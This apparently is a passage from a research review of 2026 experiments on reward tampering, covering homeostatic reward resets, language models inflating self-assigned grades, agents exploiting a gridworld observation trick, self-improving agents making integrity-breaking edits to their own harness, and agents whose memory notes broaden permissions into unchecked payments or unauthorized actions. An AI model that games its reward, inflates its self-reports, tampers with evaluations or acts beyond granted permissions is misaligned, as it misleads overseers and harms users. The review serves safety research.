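*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether reward tampering is harmless when the reward it can produce is limited. The experiment uses a *homeostatic* reward, which an agent earns by reducing its internal needs. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it has needs to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent earns reward when the drive falls and loses reward when it rises, so the homeostatic reward can total at most 0.75 per episode. Reaching the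 goal earns a separate reward of up to 1.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the reset reduced successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The optimal policy would behave differently. Metoyer checked 200 layouts per task, and on each one an agent could reset its needs once or twice, still reach the goal, and earn at least 1.46 in total, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. An analysis of incentives would therefore predict that an agent would tamper a little, harmlessly, and complete the task. The experiment doesn't contradict that analysis, which concerns optimal behaviour, but it shows that a designer can't rely on a standard learning algorithm to produce optimal behaviour.

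The agents' choices remained nearly random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would, so it would also be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. Of 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned the task. Metoyer's untested explanation is that even random presses keep the needs low, and the frequent small rewards from pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This failure to learn is a third mechanism, alongside planned and reinforced tampering.

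A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 led to success in only 3 of 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents given the 0.1 penalty would keep pressing and fail.

In the follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a better reward would resist the problem. Metoyer searched 240 candidate rewards for ones that helped agents learn in worlds without a reset action. Agents trained with the chosen reward had an average success rate of 0.83 over training. When Metoyer added the reset action and trained new agents with the same reward, the average fell to 0.14. Good performance where agents can't tamper is therefore poor evidence of how a reward will work where they can.

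These needs are the closest thing in the reward experiments to a belief that an agent can overwrite, because they are internal numbers that determine the reward and that the policy also takes as input. But they only record how recently certain events happened, so resetting them doesn't change the agent's view of the key and the door.

### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, film-review classification and summarization. In one condition, the model answered, graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. Another condition differed only in the reward, which came from an outside measure of quality instead of the model's own grade.

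An agent that sets its own reward provably does best by always giving itself the maximum, as with the delusion box. The training results were consistent with this. On summarization, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic even as it inflated its grades.

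Not all of the 0.55 should count as overconfidence, because the outside measure was ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, and even a good summary can score well below 1. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, since both used the same measure.

Training directly changes the grade a model gives itself, so the grade may not reflect what the model believes about its answer, as a belief-based reward would require. The self-graded model corresponds to the robot that scores future reports, and it fails in the predicted way. Reinforcement is enough to explain this, because any high grade the model happens to give itself makes high grades more likely. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a much more capable model would inflate its grades deliberately.

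Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the safety gridworlds, including the tomato task, without further training. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26 but its true score was 3.41, so it had benefited from the bucket's false view. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, so none of the models came close to exploiting the bucket fully. The prompts did not explain the rewards or what the bucket did, so a model may have stepped into it by accident or taken the false view for a real improvement. These scores don't show whether a model altered its observations to gain reward or was fooled by the altered observations.

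They also trained smaller models on four of the other gridworlds. Where the observed reward differed from the true reward, training increased only the observed reward. The models settled into behaviour that earned reward early, so they never discovered the safer policy. This is more consistent with the models repeating reinforced behaviour than with planning.

### Agents that edit the software around their model

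Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their *harness*, the software that supplies a language model with tools, memory and instructions. The system tests each new version on a set of tasks and keeps those that seem to do well. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit published records of four such systems, plus a research system whose agents edit their own workspaces. The auditor looked for edits that broke an integrity condition, for example by making a record inaccurate or a measurement invalid.

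| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne (the research system) | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

These rates depend on the auditor's accuracy, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a test with edits the researchers had planted, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If errors were independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may trigger fewer false alarms, though, because the researchers designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering.

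Flagged edits often survived selection. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 of them in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. This pattern is expected when a system selects for a score that its own versions can influence, even if no version plans ahead. But the definition of tampering deliberately leaves out both intent and whether an edit helped the version that made it, so the audit doesn't show that the edits survived because they raised scores.

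The audit is more relevant to state estimation than the reward experiments, because one of its categories covers the memory and context that a system passes to later iterations. However, the categories that stood out in the five systems were running tasks, evaluating results and recording them.

### Agents that write their own memory

In the most relevant recent experiments, agents write notes that they later use to interpret a situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received that note and a simulated high-stakes task, such as making a large payment, where it should have checked before acting.

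Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Across five models, a judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said.

Liang and colleagues distinguish between an agent writing a note that is too broad and an agent applying an accurate record too broadly. To isolate the second error, they gave agents the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. Unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%. On tasks with a single decision, notes did 4 to 20 times as much damage as transcripts, but when the agent had to work through a batch of items that someone had already reviewed, transcripts were about as harmful as notes. The append-only record described in the previous section would therefore prevent some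 of these errors, but not those that come from applying an accurate record too broadly.

Inspecting the notes would not be enough to catch the problem, because how broad a note looked did not reliably predict how much harm it caused. The effect also varies greatly between models. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

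*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies a similar failure in agents that track changing permissions. One model updates the memory and another acts on it, while a hidden ledger records what the user has actually allowed. The memory sometimes contained permissions the user had never given, and experiments that changed only the memory confirmed that these false permissions led to unauthorized actions.

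In these studies, an agent damages its own picture of the situation with no outside attack and no reward for doing so. The no-incentive results don't rule out such accidents, so the studies neither confirm nor contradict Claims 8 and 9.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) intervenes on beliefs more directly. The researchers took cases where an agent had ignored what it observed and added a correct description of the world to its history. The agent's beliefs became more accurate and it succeeded more often. This supports the assumption that beliefs affect actions, but it doesn't test whether an agent would corrupt its own beliefs, because the experimenters made the change and it improved them.

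A direct test of the claims would give model-based agents an action that installs a faulty estimator and check whether the three designs compared earlier using the diamond robot example choose as predicted. REALab already has most of what this test needs, since its blocks could store a simple belief, such as the probability that an apple is behind the door, instead of a reward.
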